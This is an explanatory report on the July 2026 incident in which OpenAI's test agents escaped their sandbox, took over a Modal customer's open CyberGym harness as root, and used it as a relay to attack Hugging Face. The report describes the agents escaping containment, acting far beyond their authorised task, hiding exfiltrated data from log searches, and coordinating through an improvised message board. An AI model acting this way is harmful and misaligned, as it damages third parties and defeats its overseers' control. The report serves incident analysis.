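# The compromise of a Modal Labs customer's sandbox by OpenAI agents in July 2026

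## Modal, code sandboxes and the OpenAI test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and took over a program belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a New York cloud company. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands and act on the results. The program compiled and ran code, and the customer had put it on the public internet without a login, so anyone could use it. The agents got control of it on 9 July and used it as a base for breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. A week later, Seetharaman, Satter and Cai reported for Reuters that the agents had also compromised a Modal customer, and Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) counted Modal as the second company the agents had hacked. Modal's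 executives replied that the agents had hacked a customer, not the company.

### What Modal sells

Modal runs other companies' code on computers that it manages. Seetharaman (2026), reporting for Reuters on Modal's May 2026 funding round, wrote that it gives AI companies access to the chips on which their models run and offers a sandbox where developers can test code, much of it now written by AI, before building it into their products. Modal also sells computing power for training models. Investors valued the company at $4.65 billion in the May round and at $15.75 billion in October, according to *10 Cool Companies That Raised Funding In October 2026* (Whiting, 2026). In *Modal crosses $1B in Annualized Run Rate and raises $750M Series D*, chief executive Bernhardsson (2026) wrote that usage had tripled in five months, a period that includes the July incident.

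According to Modal (2026), customers began running AI-generated code on its machines in 2023, and the company built its sandbox product for that use. By May 2026 customers had launched more than a billion sandboxes, which brought in over a third of Modal's revenue. Some of the demand comes from coding agents, which need somewhere to run the programs they write. Sandboxes are also used for reinforcement learning, a way of training models by trial and reward, in which a developer may need thousands of separate environments at once.

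Developers could run all this code on their own servers, but often nobody has read it first. A program written by a language model may delete the wrong files or never stop, and if a stranger influenced the model's instructions, it may search for passwords. Modal's *How to Run Untrusted Code Safely in Production with AI Sandboxes* compares running such code without isolation to giving an unknown contractor the keys to the whole office building. Modal sells sandboxes, but the comparison is fair. Developers want a computer that holds nothing of value, appears on demand and disappears when the job is done. According to *Sandboxes*, a page of Modal's product documentation, each sandbox runs for up to five minutes by default, and the customer can extend this to 24 hours.

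### A website that runs other people's code

A small example can explain most of the terms used to describe the episode. A programming teacher might set up a website where visitors submit short programs in the language C. The site would compile each program (turn it into something a computer can execute), run it and send back the output.

The visitor's browser sends the program to an *endpoint*, a web address where software accepts requests. The teacher can limit the endpoint to students by requiring a password or secret key with each request, a check called *authentication*. Without that check, the endpoint is *unauthenticated*, and any person or automated program that finds the address can use it.

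A *sandbox* is an isolated environment where code can run without affecting anything outside, which makes it safer to run programs written by strangers. Modal builds its sandboxes as *containers*, which are packaged environments with their own files and software. Containers can share a physical machine, but a program in one cannot see what is inside the others. OpenAI also uses the word "sandbox" for the places where it tests its models, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud. In the July episode, the agents got out of a sandbox at OpenAI and into a separate one at Modal.

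Now a visitor sends the teacher's site a program that opens a shell, which runs typed commands, and connects it to the visitor's own computer. The visitor can then do whatever the container's software permits. If the site runs submitted programs with full administrator rights, the visitor has *root access* inside the container and can read and change everything in it, including any passwords the teacher left there and the website's code, if it is in the same container.

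It does not cover the machine underneath. To reach that machine, or another customer's container on it, the visitor needs a second flaw, in the layer that separates containers from their host. Security engineers call breaking through that layer a container escape. The teacher is responsible for the first failure, but the provider would be responsible for an escape. An escape is also much more serious for a cloud company, because every customer relies on that layer.

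According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, agents inside OpenAI's own network used a recently published flaw in the Linux operating system to act outside a container on 19 July 2026. They gained root access on the machine running the container and moved from there through the connected systems, which was a full escape. At Modal, also in July, the agents obtained a root shell inside the customer's container. OpenAI reports no compromise of Modal's platform, citing Modal's own assurance.

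A container may also have *outbound access*, the ability to open connections to other systems on the internet. A program that prints prime numbers doesn't need it, but a malicious visitor with root access to the teacher's container could use it to attack other systems, store stolen files and pass along instructions. The attacks would appear to come from the cloud provider's addresses. Ordinary isolation protects the host from the sandbox, but it doesn't protect other companies that the sandbox connects to. This is roughly what happened to Hugging Face. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's technical timeline, in which the company called the outside sandbox an "external launchpad" for the agents and said they used it as a base for the entire campaign.

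### CyberGym and ExploitGym

The program on Modal had the same name as a benchmark, CyberGym. The agents that took over the program were working on a related benchmark, ExploitGym. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) came first. It collected 1,507 real security flaws, all since repaired, from 188 open-source software projects. In the standard task, an agent receives the source code from before the repair and a short description of the flaw, and must produce a proof of concept, meaning an input that triggers the flaw. For instance, an agent might be told that a video program mishandles a certain field in a file, and would have to construct a file that makes the program write beyond the memory set aside for it. The benchmark's software scores the input automatically by running both the old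 and repaired versions of the program on it. The agent succeeds if the old version crashes in the expected way and the repaired version does not.

An agent can submit many attempts and sees the result of each, including the program's output. Running CyberGym therefore requires a service that accepts files from an agent and runs deliberately vulnerable software on them. Such a service closely resembles the teacher's website and needs careful isolation for the same reason.

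*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of the same name in May 2026. CyberGym ends once the agent has found an input that crashes the target program. ExploitGym gives the agent that input and asks it to build a working exploit, an attack that makes the target run code of the attacker's choosing. Each target holds a secret string, the flag, that the agent has no legitimate way to read, so submitting the correct flag shows that the agent obtained rights it should not have had. In the published version, another AI agent then reviews the attempt and decides whether it used the intended flaw or an easier route.

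Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 520 concern ordinary programs such as the video tool FFmpeg, 185 concern the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and 193 concern the core of Linux. The researchers can switch standard defences on or off for each task. At the time of publication, with a two-hour limit and the defences off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (17%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13%), while most of the other models tested solved fifteen or fewer. OpenAI later counted 198 tasks that none of its models had ever answered correctly before the incident.

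Dawn Song's group at the University of California, Berkeley, built CyberGym, and several of the same researchers built ExploitGym with colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, UC Santa Barbara and Arizona State University. Most of ExploitGym's tasks on ordinary programs come from CyberGym. Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google co-authored the ExploitGym paper, but the academic authors designed the benchmark. The companies commented on the design, provided access to models and helped run some experiments. In June 2026 the Berkeley group added *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a version with 920 flaws in which an agent has to find the flaw, demonstrate it and write the repair.

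None of this establishes who was running the program on Modal. Other people download benchmarks and set them up themselves, so the name CyberGym on an application identifies only the software.

### OpenAI's test and the wider incident

OpenAI ran ExploitGym in-house, with some of its usual safeguards off. A model sold to the public normally refuses to help with an attack, and separate programs called classifiers screen its activity for dangerous hacking. OpenAI (2026) explained that for the test it used models with a reduced tendency to refuse and left out the classifiers it uses in its products, in order to measure the most the models could do. This is a normal way to test hacking ability, since a model that refuses to hack gets a low score that doesn't show what it can do. The main experiments in the ExploitGym paper also ran with safeguards disabled, under special access programmes. But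 OpenAI was prompting capable models to attack software, and with fewer safeguards it relied more heavily on the sandbox to contain the attacks.

The test sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they could reach an internal package repository, a server that supplies software libraries, which was connected to the internet. Starting on 8 July, agents exploited a flaw in the repository to get out of the sandboxes. They took over the Modal customer's application the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems, looking for solutions to their test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the intrusion public on 16 July, when the company could tell that AI agents had carried it out but not whose they were. OpenAI found the connection on 20 July and took responsibility the following day.

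Two models were involved. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which Fortune (2026) described at the time as OpenAI's latest and most powerful public model. The other is publicly known only as "Internal Model 1", the label OpenAI used in August. OpenAI called this second model "pre-release" in its first statement, but added a week later that it was a research prototype the company had never meant to release. The prototype is about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for working with other agents, among other things.

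According to OpenAI, the prototype carried out the main chain of break-ins at Hugging Face and took over the application on Modal. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. They reproduced one of the attacks on Hugging Face's servers and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. OpenAI does not mention any activity at Modal in its account of what GPT-5.6 Sol did.

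## Modal's public account and how it was reported

Most public information about the break-in on Modal comes from three companies, each with something at stake. Modal could inspect its own machines, but it sells isolation and needed customers to believe that the isolation had held. OpenAI had records of what its agents did, but it also had an interest in keeping the list of victims short. Hugging Face, the main victim, had little reason to play anything down. It had recovered some of the agents' logs from the Modal customer's sandbox but could not see the machine that sandbox ran on. The customer would know the application best, but neither Modal nor OpenAI has named it.

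### The order of disclosure

On 27 July, eleven days after its first notice, Hugging Face published a detailed timeline of the attack. It wrote that the agents had abused a "public code-evaluation external sandbox hosted on a third-party provider's infrastructure", a phrase that Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted two days later. Hugging Face did not name the provider.

Reuters named Modal the next day in *OpenAI's rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026), which relied on Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, and two other people familiar with the matter. Bubna said the agent had exploited vulnerable code that a customer had written and was hosting on Modal. He said the customer had published an unauthenticated endpoint that let anyone on the internet run code in its sandboxes. He added that "Modal's platform or isolation were not compromised in any way."

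Axios, Fortune and Bloomberg soon confirmed the story. Fortune's report was Nolan (2026), *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*, and Claims Journal reprinted Bloomberg's as *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026). All three outlets quoted Bubna, who gave them nearly the same statement. He was therefore the only source that they and Reuters cited on the condition of Modal's platform. Reuters' two unnamed sources supported the basic fact that the agents had compromised a Modal customer, but Reuters attributed nothing to them about the platform.

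Hugging Face revised its timeline on 29 July. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported that the company had "quietly" changed the post to make clear that the agents had not hacked Modal. She quoted a new line that said Modal's infrastructure "was not compromised in any way". In the version Schneier quoted on 3 August, the agents had abused a code-evaluation harness (software that runs and scores submitted programs) "hosted by a user of a third-party infrastructure provider". Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, dates a correction about third parties, including the application's CyberGym label, to 30 July, so Hugging Face may have edited the page more than once.

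The edit was fair to Modal, because a reader of the original could easily have concluded that the provider itself ran the sandbox. But the edit is weak evidence about Modal's systems, because Bubna had already given Axios the same words about infrastructure, and Hugging Face was probably repeating his assurance rather than reporting its own finding.

Modal also published a short note, probably on 29 July. The note is undated, but Arkolith's *Modal Says OpenAI Agent Used Customer Sandbox* (2026), a news item from that day, attributes the same account to Modal. The note also describes Hugging Face's timeline as naming Modal, which only the edited version does.

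OpenAI did not name Modal until its technical report of 26 August, four weeks after Reuters had done so. Before then, it declined to discuss Modal with Reuters and did not answer Fortune's questions about it, referring both to an update that identified no outside service.

### A second company, or a customer of one

Reuters worded its headline carefully, saying the agent had compromised "a customer at a second tech firm". Other reports were less precise. Axios referred to a "second account" in its headline but to a second company in the article, just above Bubna's denial. Nolan's headline for Fortune said the agents had breached a customer, but her first sentence said they had breached a second technology company. Forlini wrote that, by Modal's account, the agent had accessed "its systems", and a few lines later reported Hugging Face's clarification that Modal had not been hacked.

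Of the reports on the incident, The Next Web's departed furthest from Modal's account. *OpenAI's rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported Bubna's distinction accurately in the text, but its headline said he had confirmed something he had denied. The article also named the customer's benchmark as ExploitGym, citing Axios, which had reported CyberGym.

Modal's other customers would have had reason to check their data and replace their passwords if the agents had breached the company itself, but not if the agents breached only one customer's application. In that case, they might still have wanted to check whether they had left their own applications open to outsiders.

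The word "account" can also mislead. Bloomberg and The Next Web both wrote that the agents had got into a customer's account at Modal, which suggests that they had the customer's login and could control everything the customer ran there. Modal's note and OpenAI's August report describe control of only a single application and its container.

### Modal's note, claim by claim

Modal's note is under 200 words. It opens by claiming that the company's platform and isolation "were not compromised in any way", which takes longer to check than the note's other claims.

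Modal says the exposed application belonged to a customer, who had left it open without authentication. OpenAI agreed in August that the endpoint did not require authentication.

According to OpenAI's list of events, on 9 July agents shared an API key for the application and full instructions for exploiting it, using a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's package repository. This is hard to reconcile with Modal's account, because an open application shouldn't need an API key. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which summarises OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in August, also describes an insecure application "with a weak API key". Perhaps the application had a key but never checked it, or checked it only for some functions. Neither company has explained the discrepancy. It matters little for Modal's account, because the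 customer would be responsible for a weak key as well as for a missing one.

Bubna's version also differs slightly from the note. He told Axios that the customer's code had a vulnerability, which suggests that the agents exploited a flaw. In the note, Modal describes a program built to run strangers' code, which suggests that the agents used it as intended and that the mistake was to leave it open. In OpenAI's account, which falls somewhere between the two, the application required no login, but the agents still had to exploit it to get a root shell.

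Modal also states that the attacker's code ran inside that customer's own container, within the normal boundary of its sandboxes, and OpenAI again agrees. The effects reached much further. OpenAI lists several uses of the container as an outbound relay, including querying other companies' services with exposed credentials and publishing results to Hugging Face repositories. These uses are compatible with Modal's statement, which describes only where the code ran.

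Modal also states that no other customers' workloads were affected, which only Modal is in a position to know. In July, OpenAI wrote more cautiously that it had "not seen evidence" of broader impact on the outside providers or on other accounts. Modal's statement does not cover the customer whose container the agents controlled. Stanciuc noted at the time that neither company had said whether the agents took any data.

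Finally, Modal writes that customers can open sandboxes to unauthenticated traffic but that this is "never the default". Unlike the other claims, this one describes the product, so an outsider can check it against Modal's documentation. The claim covers only sandboxes, but Modal says the customer had deployed its application to an endpoint, which passed code to a sandbox. Modal does not say in the note what the default is for endpoints.

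Modal advises customers running anything open to the internet to require authentication, accept connections only from approved addresses, limit outbound access to what the program needs, and treat all submitted code as untrusted. It gives a security email address for questions. Neither the note nor Bubna's statements mention any change by Modal to its product, monitoring or rules, and no later announcement of such a change in response to the incident is known.

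### The four accounts

On 28 July, OpenAI referred reporters to an update that mentioned four accounts on four outside services. OpenAI said its models had found and used "publicly exposed credentials", meaning passwords, keys or tokens left where others could find them. The models used one account as an outbound relay and staging path, and another to store data. They only read from the other two, which OpenAI said played no part in compromising Hugging Face. OpenAI separately counted public web tools, such as sites for sharing text or taking screenshots, that the agents had used without compromising any account.

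A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Modal was one of the four services. The relay account was probably the one on Modal, since OpenAI in August described the Modal customer's container as an outbound relay and a launchpad. The storage account matches the one at a service that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1", where agents used a leaked credential to store stolen credentials and attack files between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI's August section on third parties covers these two cases but does not identify the services behind the read-only accounts. Nolan counted Hugging Face among the four, but OpenAI had written of "other" services, which suggests that Hugging Face was not one of them.

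Modal only partly fits the description. In July OpenAI wrote that the agents had used exposed credentials to get into accounts, while Modal described an application that required no credentials. OpenAI's August report is closer to Modal's version, since it describes a leaked credential at Organization 1 and an exploited application on Modal. Either OpenAI used "account" loosely in July, or it was counting the API key that the agents had shared. Reuters' source may well be right that Modal was among the four, but that doesn't show that the agents ever had the customer's Modal login.

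In the same update, OpenAI distinguished these cases from the attack on Hugging Face, which it called a "platform-level compromise". If Modal was one of the four, OpenAI was already treating its case as less serious on the day Bubna first spoke publicly. OpenAI gave no evidence for that judgement.

### Whether the platform was intact

Modal's main claim would be false only if the agents had escaped from the customer's container. Such an escape was plausible. OpenAI reports that on 11 July one of the agents went from a compromised program at Hugging Face to root access on the production machine that ran it, and that on 19 July others escaped from a container in OpenAI's own network. Both escapes depended on the particular settings and flaws of those systems, so they don't show that Modal's isolation would have failed, but they make it reasonable to ask how Modal knows that it held.

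In its August report, OpenAI also says that Modal's platform was not compromised, but it quotes Modal's own assurance in the same sentence. OpenAI does not say whether it reached this conclusion from its own records or took it from Modal, so the statement may not be independent confirmation. OpenAI's records could have shown an agent trying to escape the sandbox, but not the state of Modal's machines.

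Other parts of the report give Modal's claim some support. OpenAI describes root access on Hugging Face's machines and an embarrassing escape in its own network, and its list of events includes several steps at Modal, none outside the customer's container. Having admitted all that, OpenAI would have had little reason to hide an escape at Modal if it knew of one. The agents also may not have needed to escape, since the container already gave them root access and a route to the internet. OpenAI could still have missed an escape.

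OpenAI said on 29 July that the security company CrowdStrike was helping it validate its understanding of the incident, including the "impact to other third parties". In August, OpenAI wrote that outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, had helped validate key findings, but it did not list those findings or say that anyone had examined Modal's systems.

Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying its agents' messages and transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that confirming the claims in OpenAI's report was outside the researchers' scope, that they had not seen the report before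 publication, and that their data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. The analysis provides independent evidence of how the agents behaved, but the researchers did not inspect Modal.

Modal's claim that its platform was intact is probably true. It fits what OpenAI and Hugging Face have published, and nobody has produced evidence against it. But no independent confirmation has come to light. Bubna's statements, Modal's note, Hugging Face's edit and the quotation in OpenAI's report all seem to come from Modal. Better evidence would be an outside examiner's report on the logs of the machine that ran the container, or at least an account from Modal of what it checked.

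### What Modal has not said

Modal has not said when it learned of the intrusion. Bubna's statement began with "We're aware" but did not say who had told Modal. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, so it could not have told Modal of their role before then. On 28 July, OpenAI wrote that it would "continue to notify service owners directly", which implies that it had already contacted some of them. Hugging Face might have contacted Modal earlier, since it recovered logs from the customer's sandbox while it was still fighting off the intrusion. Modal has not said whether it helped recover them.

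Modal also has not said whether its own monitoring detected anything. The agents used the customer's container between 9 and 13 July and, among other things, connected it to Hugging Face's private network. Modal might have seen unusual traffic and mistaken it for ordinary use of a program built to run strangers' code, or it might not have been monitoring individual customers' traffic at all. It has not said when the application went offline, or whether Modal suspended it or the customer took it down. It declined to discuss the CyberGym connection with Axios. Customer confidentiality could explain some of this silence, but Modal could give the date it learned of the intrusion without identifying anyone.

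According to OpenAI's chronology, agents had an interactive root shell in the customer's container by 20:16 UTC on 9 July and first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July. That left about 32 hours in which anyone who noticed the takeover could have shut the container down, removing the agents' base before they extracted the secrets.

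## The customer's exposed application

The open application, which Hugging Face calls a code-evaluation harness, seems from Modal's description to have had an endpoint that received code and a separate sandbox that compiled and ran it. The agents probably controlled the sandbox, since OpenAI reports that their commands ran as root "inside the sandbox container". Root access would have exposed whatever the customer kept there, but perhaps not the program behind the endpoint or any passwords stored with it.

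If so, the agents must have gone through several containers, because a Modal sandbox lasts 24 hours at most and they used the application from 9 to 13 July. According to Hugging Face's account, extracted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, each short-lived evaluation environment "started from scratch" and the agent rebuilt its tools and carried on. Hugging Face may have meant the customer's sandboxes or OpenAI's test sandboxes. If it meant the customer's, shutting down a single container would not have stopped the agents, because the endpoint would have given them another.

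### Why anyone would run such a service

CyberGym, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, relies on a service roughly like this one for automatic scoring. The UK government publishes a version that keeps the vulnerable and repaired programs in separate containers and passes each submitted file to both. Anyone evaluating or training a model on CyberGym has to run something similar. A cloud sandbox is a sensible place to run it because the programs are deliberately vulnerable.

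The customer has not explained why the scoring service had no login, but convenience is a plausible reason. The agent being tested often runs on a different machine from the scoring service, so the service needs an address the agent can reach. A public address with no login takes the least work to set up, and a researcher who expects to use it for a week may not consider that strangers could find it.

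The compiling is harder to explain. In CyberGym's standard task, an agent only has to produce an input that crashes an existing program, so the service doesn't need to compile anything the agent wrote. The customer had apparently added this step, for reasons that can only be inferred. Agents write repairs in CyberGym-E2E and working attacks in ExploitGym, two newer benchmarks from the same researchers, so both involve building and running new code. The customer may have been adapting CyberGym for similar work, or may just have wanted a convenient way for an agent to test its ideas.

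Anything called CyberGym was likely to be relevant to agents working on ExploitGym, because most of ExploitGym's tasks on ordinary programs come from the older benchmark of that name. The agents also encountered the name inside OpenAI's own test. According to OpenAI, one agent tried to replace a "trusted CyberGym image" (the packaged files from which a container starts) in OpenAI's package repository so that the computer it had been assigned to attack would start up running the agent's code. An outside CyberGym service might have held copies of the same vulnerable programs, other people's successful submissions or clues about the scoring.

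The application also offered a computer with outbound access, which would have been valuable to agents with no direct internet connection, whatever the application was called. Most of the uses OpenAI lists involve relaying requests and results. The agents also pursued CyberGym material. On 12 July, one used the customer's container to download a 731 MB private CyberGym file from a user's Hugging Face account.

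Nobody has explained how the agents found the application. OpenAI's chronology first mentions it when instructions for exploiting it were already on the agents' message board. An agent may have searched for CyberGym by name, or come across an open code-running service and noticed the name afterwards. A source told Axios that the agent reached the application while trying to complete its evaluation, which is consistent with either possibility.

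### Who ran it

Axios reported the same source's claim that the application was part of infrastructure tied to CyberGym, which Axios called the project behind ExploitGym. On 29 July, Arkolith summarised the first published version of Hugging Face's timeline as describing the abuse of an "existing CyberGym execution harness". Neither report said that the Berkeley researchers ran the application, and "tied to" could mean only that somebody had installed their software. But a reader could easily conclude from Axios's wording that the researchers had left one of their own servers open, and the timeline may have encouraged the same conclusion.

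Jingxuan He, who worked on CyberGym at Berkeley, said that developers use several versions of the benchmark and that he didn't know who might have been responsible for the one on Modal (Bloomberg, reprinted in Claims Journal, 2026). He added that whoever set it up had done so insecurely, since anyone on the internet could reach it. This is the only known public comment on the application by someone from the CyberGym or ExploitGym teams. It gives reason to doubt that his group ran the server, since he would be unlikely to describe his own group's work this way. But he was speaking only of his own knowledge, so a colleague could still have set it up.

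Hugging Face then corrected its timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to Dubach, the edit of 30 July stated that an unknown third party had deployed the harness and labelled it CyberGym, and that the harness exposed an endpoint the original CyberGym software does not provide. The security company Anzenna gives much the same account in *The agent was cheating on a test*, which places the flaw in the harness that a Modal user had deployed and says this harness had a path for running arbitrary code that the original lacks. Anzenna lists Hugging Face's timeline among its sources, so its agreement with Dubach shows only that both read the timeline the same way.

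Hugging Face's revised summary, as quoted by Schneier, confirms part of this. The revision replaced a provider's sandbox with a user's harness, which changed the object as well as its owner, since a harness is the customer's software and a sandbox is the environment Modal supplies. The summary doesn't mention the CyberGym label or the extra endpoint. The public evidence for those details is Dubach's and Anzenna's descriptions.

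Modal's note supports the point about the endpoint, though it does not mention CyberGym. Modal wrote that the application compiled and ran any code sent to it, which the standard benchmark does not require. Both Modal, which hosted the application, and the company that recovered logs from it describe a setup that differed from standard CyberGym. The weakness therefore probably came from the customer's changes and not from the researchers' software.

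The revised summary also states that ExploitGym's maintainers and their infrastructure had no involvement in running "that evaluation environment". In context, the phrase refers to OpenAI's internal test, which OpenAI ran on its own machines, so the statement does not cover the application on Modal. The evidence that the researchers did not run that application is He's comment and the reported description of an unknown third party.

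In the same edit, Hugging Face also softened its claim that the agents had accessed "ExploitGym/CyberGym challenge solutions" in five customer datasets. It now says only that the datasets' names and files "suggest a connection" to the benchmarks' challenges and solutions. With both changes, Hugging Face withdrew a claim about something's origin that it had inferred from a name.

Modal's customer has not been publicly identified. "Unknown" in Hugging Face's correction presumably means unknown to Hugging Face, since Modal has described the customer's application in some detail and must be able to tell whose it was. A university group, an AI company, a security firm or a hobbyist could all have had reason to run CyberGym, and no published evidence favours one over another.

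### The CyberGym API key

OpenAI wrote in its report that agents shared a "CyberGym API key" for the application, but also that its endpoint "did not require authentication". OpenAI has not explained this discrepancy, so any account of it is inference.

The customer may have protected some parts of the application with a key and left another part open. OpenAI's statement concerns "the application endpoint", and an application can have several endpoints. This explanation would fit Hugging Face's correction well. If the original software checks a key before certain functions, a customer who added a function for running code could have forgotten to add the check. The agents would then have shared the key because it was useful for something else in the application.

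The open endpoint may instead have required a key that was so easy to find or guess that it kept nobody out. Willison's summary of OpenAI's August talk mentions a weak API key, and OpenAI discusses Modal under a heading about third parties "whose publicly exposed credentials were used by agents". If a key was printed in public code, someone might loosely call the endpoint unauthenticated. But Modal and OpenAI both state without qualification that the application required no authentication, and both were writing about security, where "authentication" has a fairly exact meaning.

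The key may also have come from somewhere else. OpenAI's phrase could refer to a key for CyberGym software in general, posted next to instructions for attacking this copy. The agents were handling CyberGym containers in OpenAI's test and might have found a key there. They probably did not take it from the customer's container, because OpenAI dates the message to before the first code execution at Modal.

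The most likely of these explanations is that the application was partly protected, because this fits the most evidence and requires reading the fewest words loosely. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the agents' message with the key removed. The answer could affect the legal question of whether the agents had authorisation, since using someone else's key differs from using a service that requires no key.

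### In what sense this was a compromise

If the application would run anything for anyone, it isn't obvious what the agents had left to exploit. The answer depends on which of their actions count as exploitation.

Sending the application a program and receiving the output was ordinary use, just as it is for a visitor to the programming teacher's website described earlier. The customer probably expected benchmark submissions from its own agents, not OpenAI's, but the application did not distinguish between them. If the agents had stopped there, they would have been uninvited users of a public service.

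The agents may not have needed to bypass any security controls to get administrator (root) rights either. OpenAI records an early stage at which agents could run one command per submission and "prove code executes as root inside the sandbox container". This wording suggests that the application already ran every submission as root and the agents discovered this. If so, the customer was giving each visitor full control of a container for as long as the submission ran.

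Two of the agents then used this to open an interactive shell, which the application did not normally offer. With single submissions, an agent had to package each command separately and wait for the answer. A shell stays open, so the agent could enter one command after another and react to the results, much as it would on its own computer, while working in the container. Hugging Face's logs apparently captured both methods, since the company matched the recovered actions to shell commands and to "evaluation submissions".

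It is unclear whether the customer's code also had a flaw. Bubna told Axios that it did, and Anzenna mentions "a command injection on the launchpad". In a command injection, a program inserts a visitor's text into an operating system command without checking it, which allows the visitor to add commands of their own. For example, if a service asks for a file name and then tells the system to open that file, a visitor could submit a name followed by a second command, and the system would carry out both.

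A flaw like that would fit Modal's description. The customer might have meant submitted code to run under certain limits, and the injection might have let the agents run commands outside them. Bubna may instead have been calling the open endpoint itself a vulnerability, as many security engineers would. The application's source code would show which explanation is right, but neither Modal nor the customer has published it.

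Using the container against other companies was much more clearly unauthorized. OpenAI reports that agents forwarded requests from it through tunnels, temporary connections that hide where traffic starts, and returned the results through public text-sharing sites. They ran much of the attack on Hugging Face from it. A customer who offers to run strangers' code has not agreed to its use in attacks on others, just as a library that lets anyone use its computers has not agreed to their use for bank fraud.

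"Compromise" is a fair word for what happened to the application, because the agents gained lasting control of something that was not theirs and used it to harm others. OpenAI also uses the word, referring to a "compromised CyberGym customer workload". The introduction to its report says that the agents conducted exploitation against Hugging Face and "one other service", which is presumably this application. But the word can make the takeover sound more difficult than it was. To break into Hugging Face, the agents had to find previously unknown weaknesses in the company's systems. At Modal, they found a service that already ran strangers' code, probably as root, and built a better connection to it. The Modal case is therefore much weaker evidence of how well the agents could hack.

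### Harm to the customer

The agents could have read everything in the container, but nobody has said what it held. A plain copy of the CyberGym benchmark would contain few secrets, because the software flaws it uses are already public, but a working copy might also contain earlier submissions, unpublished solutions or keys to the customer's other services.

OpenAI's description of the takeover covers what the agents did from the container, and neither mentions nor rules out theft of the customer's data. In the same section, OpenAI says agents used a storage account at a service it calls Organization 1. It found no evidence of an effect on the confidentiality, integrity or accessibility of that organisation's data or systems, beyond the use of one account. OpenAI reports no such finding for Modal's customer, and its assurance in the Modal case concerns the platform rather than the customer's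 files.

Of those three standards, the breach clearly violated integrity, since outsiders with root access could change anything in the container. If the sandboxes were short-lived, any changes may have disappeared with them. It is unknown whether the customer lost confidential data or whether the agents slowed or interrupted the service for its intended users.

The container also came to hold other people's stolen data. The clearest example is the 731 MB CyberGym file, which came from a private Hugging Face account whose owner OpenAI does not identify. The file and the Modal customer both carried the CyberGym name, but that is not enough to conclude that the file belonged to the customer.

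The customer's costs are not public. Cloud companies generally charge for computing time, so the customer may have had to pay for part of the attack, unless Modal cancelled the charges. The customer would also have had to secure the application or take it down, and replace any keys stored there.

In July, OpenAI promised to notify "service owners", which could have meant Modal, its customer or both. Modal was able to contact the customer directly once it had traced the application. Neither OpenAI nor Modal has said publicly whether or when anyone told the customer.

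## What the recovered logs show the agents did

OpenAI and Hugging Face have each published a chronology that covers the agents' time in the Modal customer's sandbox. OpenAI's is a table of key events from its own investigation, at the end of its August report. Hugging Face based its chronology largely on logs it recovered from the sandbox. The two chronologies agree on the main course of the attack but differ by several hours on when the agents first ran code in the sandbox.

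### How Hugging Face reconstructed the attack

In the summary that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face reports recovering about 17,600 actions, which it grouped into about 6,280 clusters. The recovered actions span almost 108 hours, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The summary doesn't define a cluster, but clusters average fewer than three actions, so a cluster was probably a short run of related steps.

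Hugging Face then compared these actions with its own server logs. If a command in the sandbox tried to upload a file to Hugging Face at a certain minute, for example, the server logs should show whether the file arrived. The reconstruction is therefore most reliable for the attack on Hugging Face and less reliable for the takeover of the sandbox, which Hugging Face's servers could not record.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an IT company's digest, gives the number of actions for each day: 3,779 on 9 July, 1,135 on 10 July, 7,677 on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. These add up to 17,613, the exact total in the animated replay that Hugging Face published with its timeline. More than a quarter of the actions came on the first two days, before the agents had extracted any of Hugging Face's secrets, so it would be wrong to speak of 17,600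 attacks on the company. Hugging Face also wrote, in a passage that skybrian-links reproduces, that most of the actions "went nowhere".

The agents had split much of the data they sent and stored into pieces, scrambled it with a secret key and compressed it, so an ordinary search of the logs for passwords missed most of them. According to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), a summary by a machine-learning software company, the agents had leaked the key in the logs. With help from GLM-5.2, an AI model that anyone can download and run, Hugging Face worked out the scrambling scheme, recovered the key and found about four times as many stolen secrets as before. It had first tried two of Anthropic's Claude models, but their safeguards blocked them from analysing the attack code. Running GLM-5.2 on its own computers also meant that Hugging Face didn't have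 to send the stolen passwords to another company.

An AI model's decoding is easy to check, because the wrong key produces nonsense. The grouping of actions into clusters and phases involves more judgement, and outsiders can't check it from the representative commands Hugging Face has shown them, with passwords and internal names removed. Hugging Face also decoded only "most" of the scrambled material, so some of what the agents sent remains unread.

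### How Hugging Face got the logs

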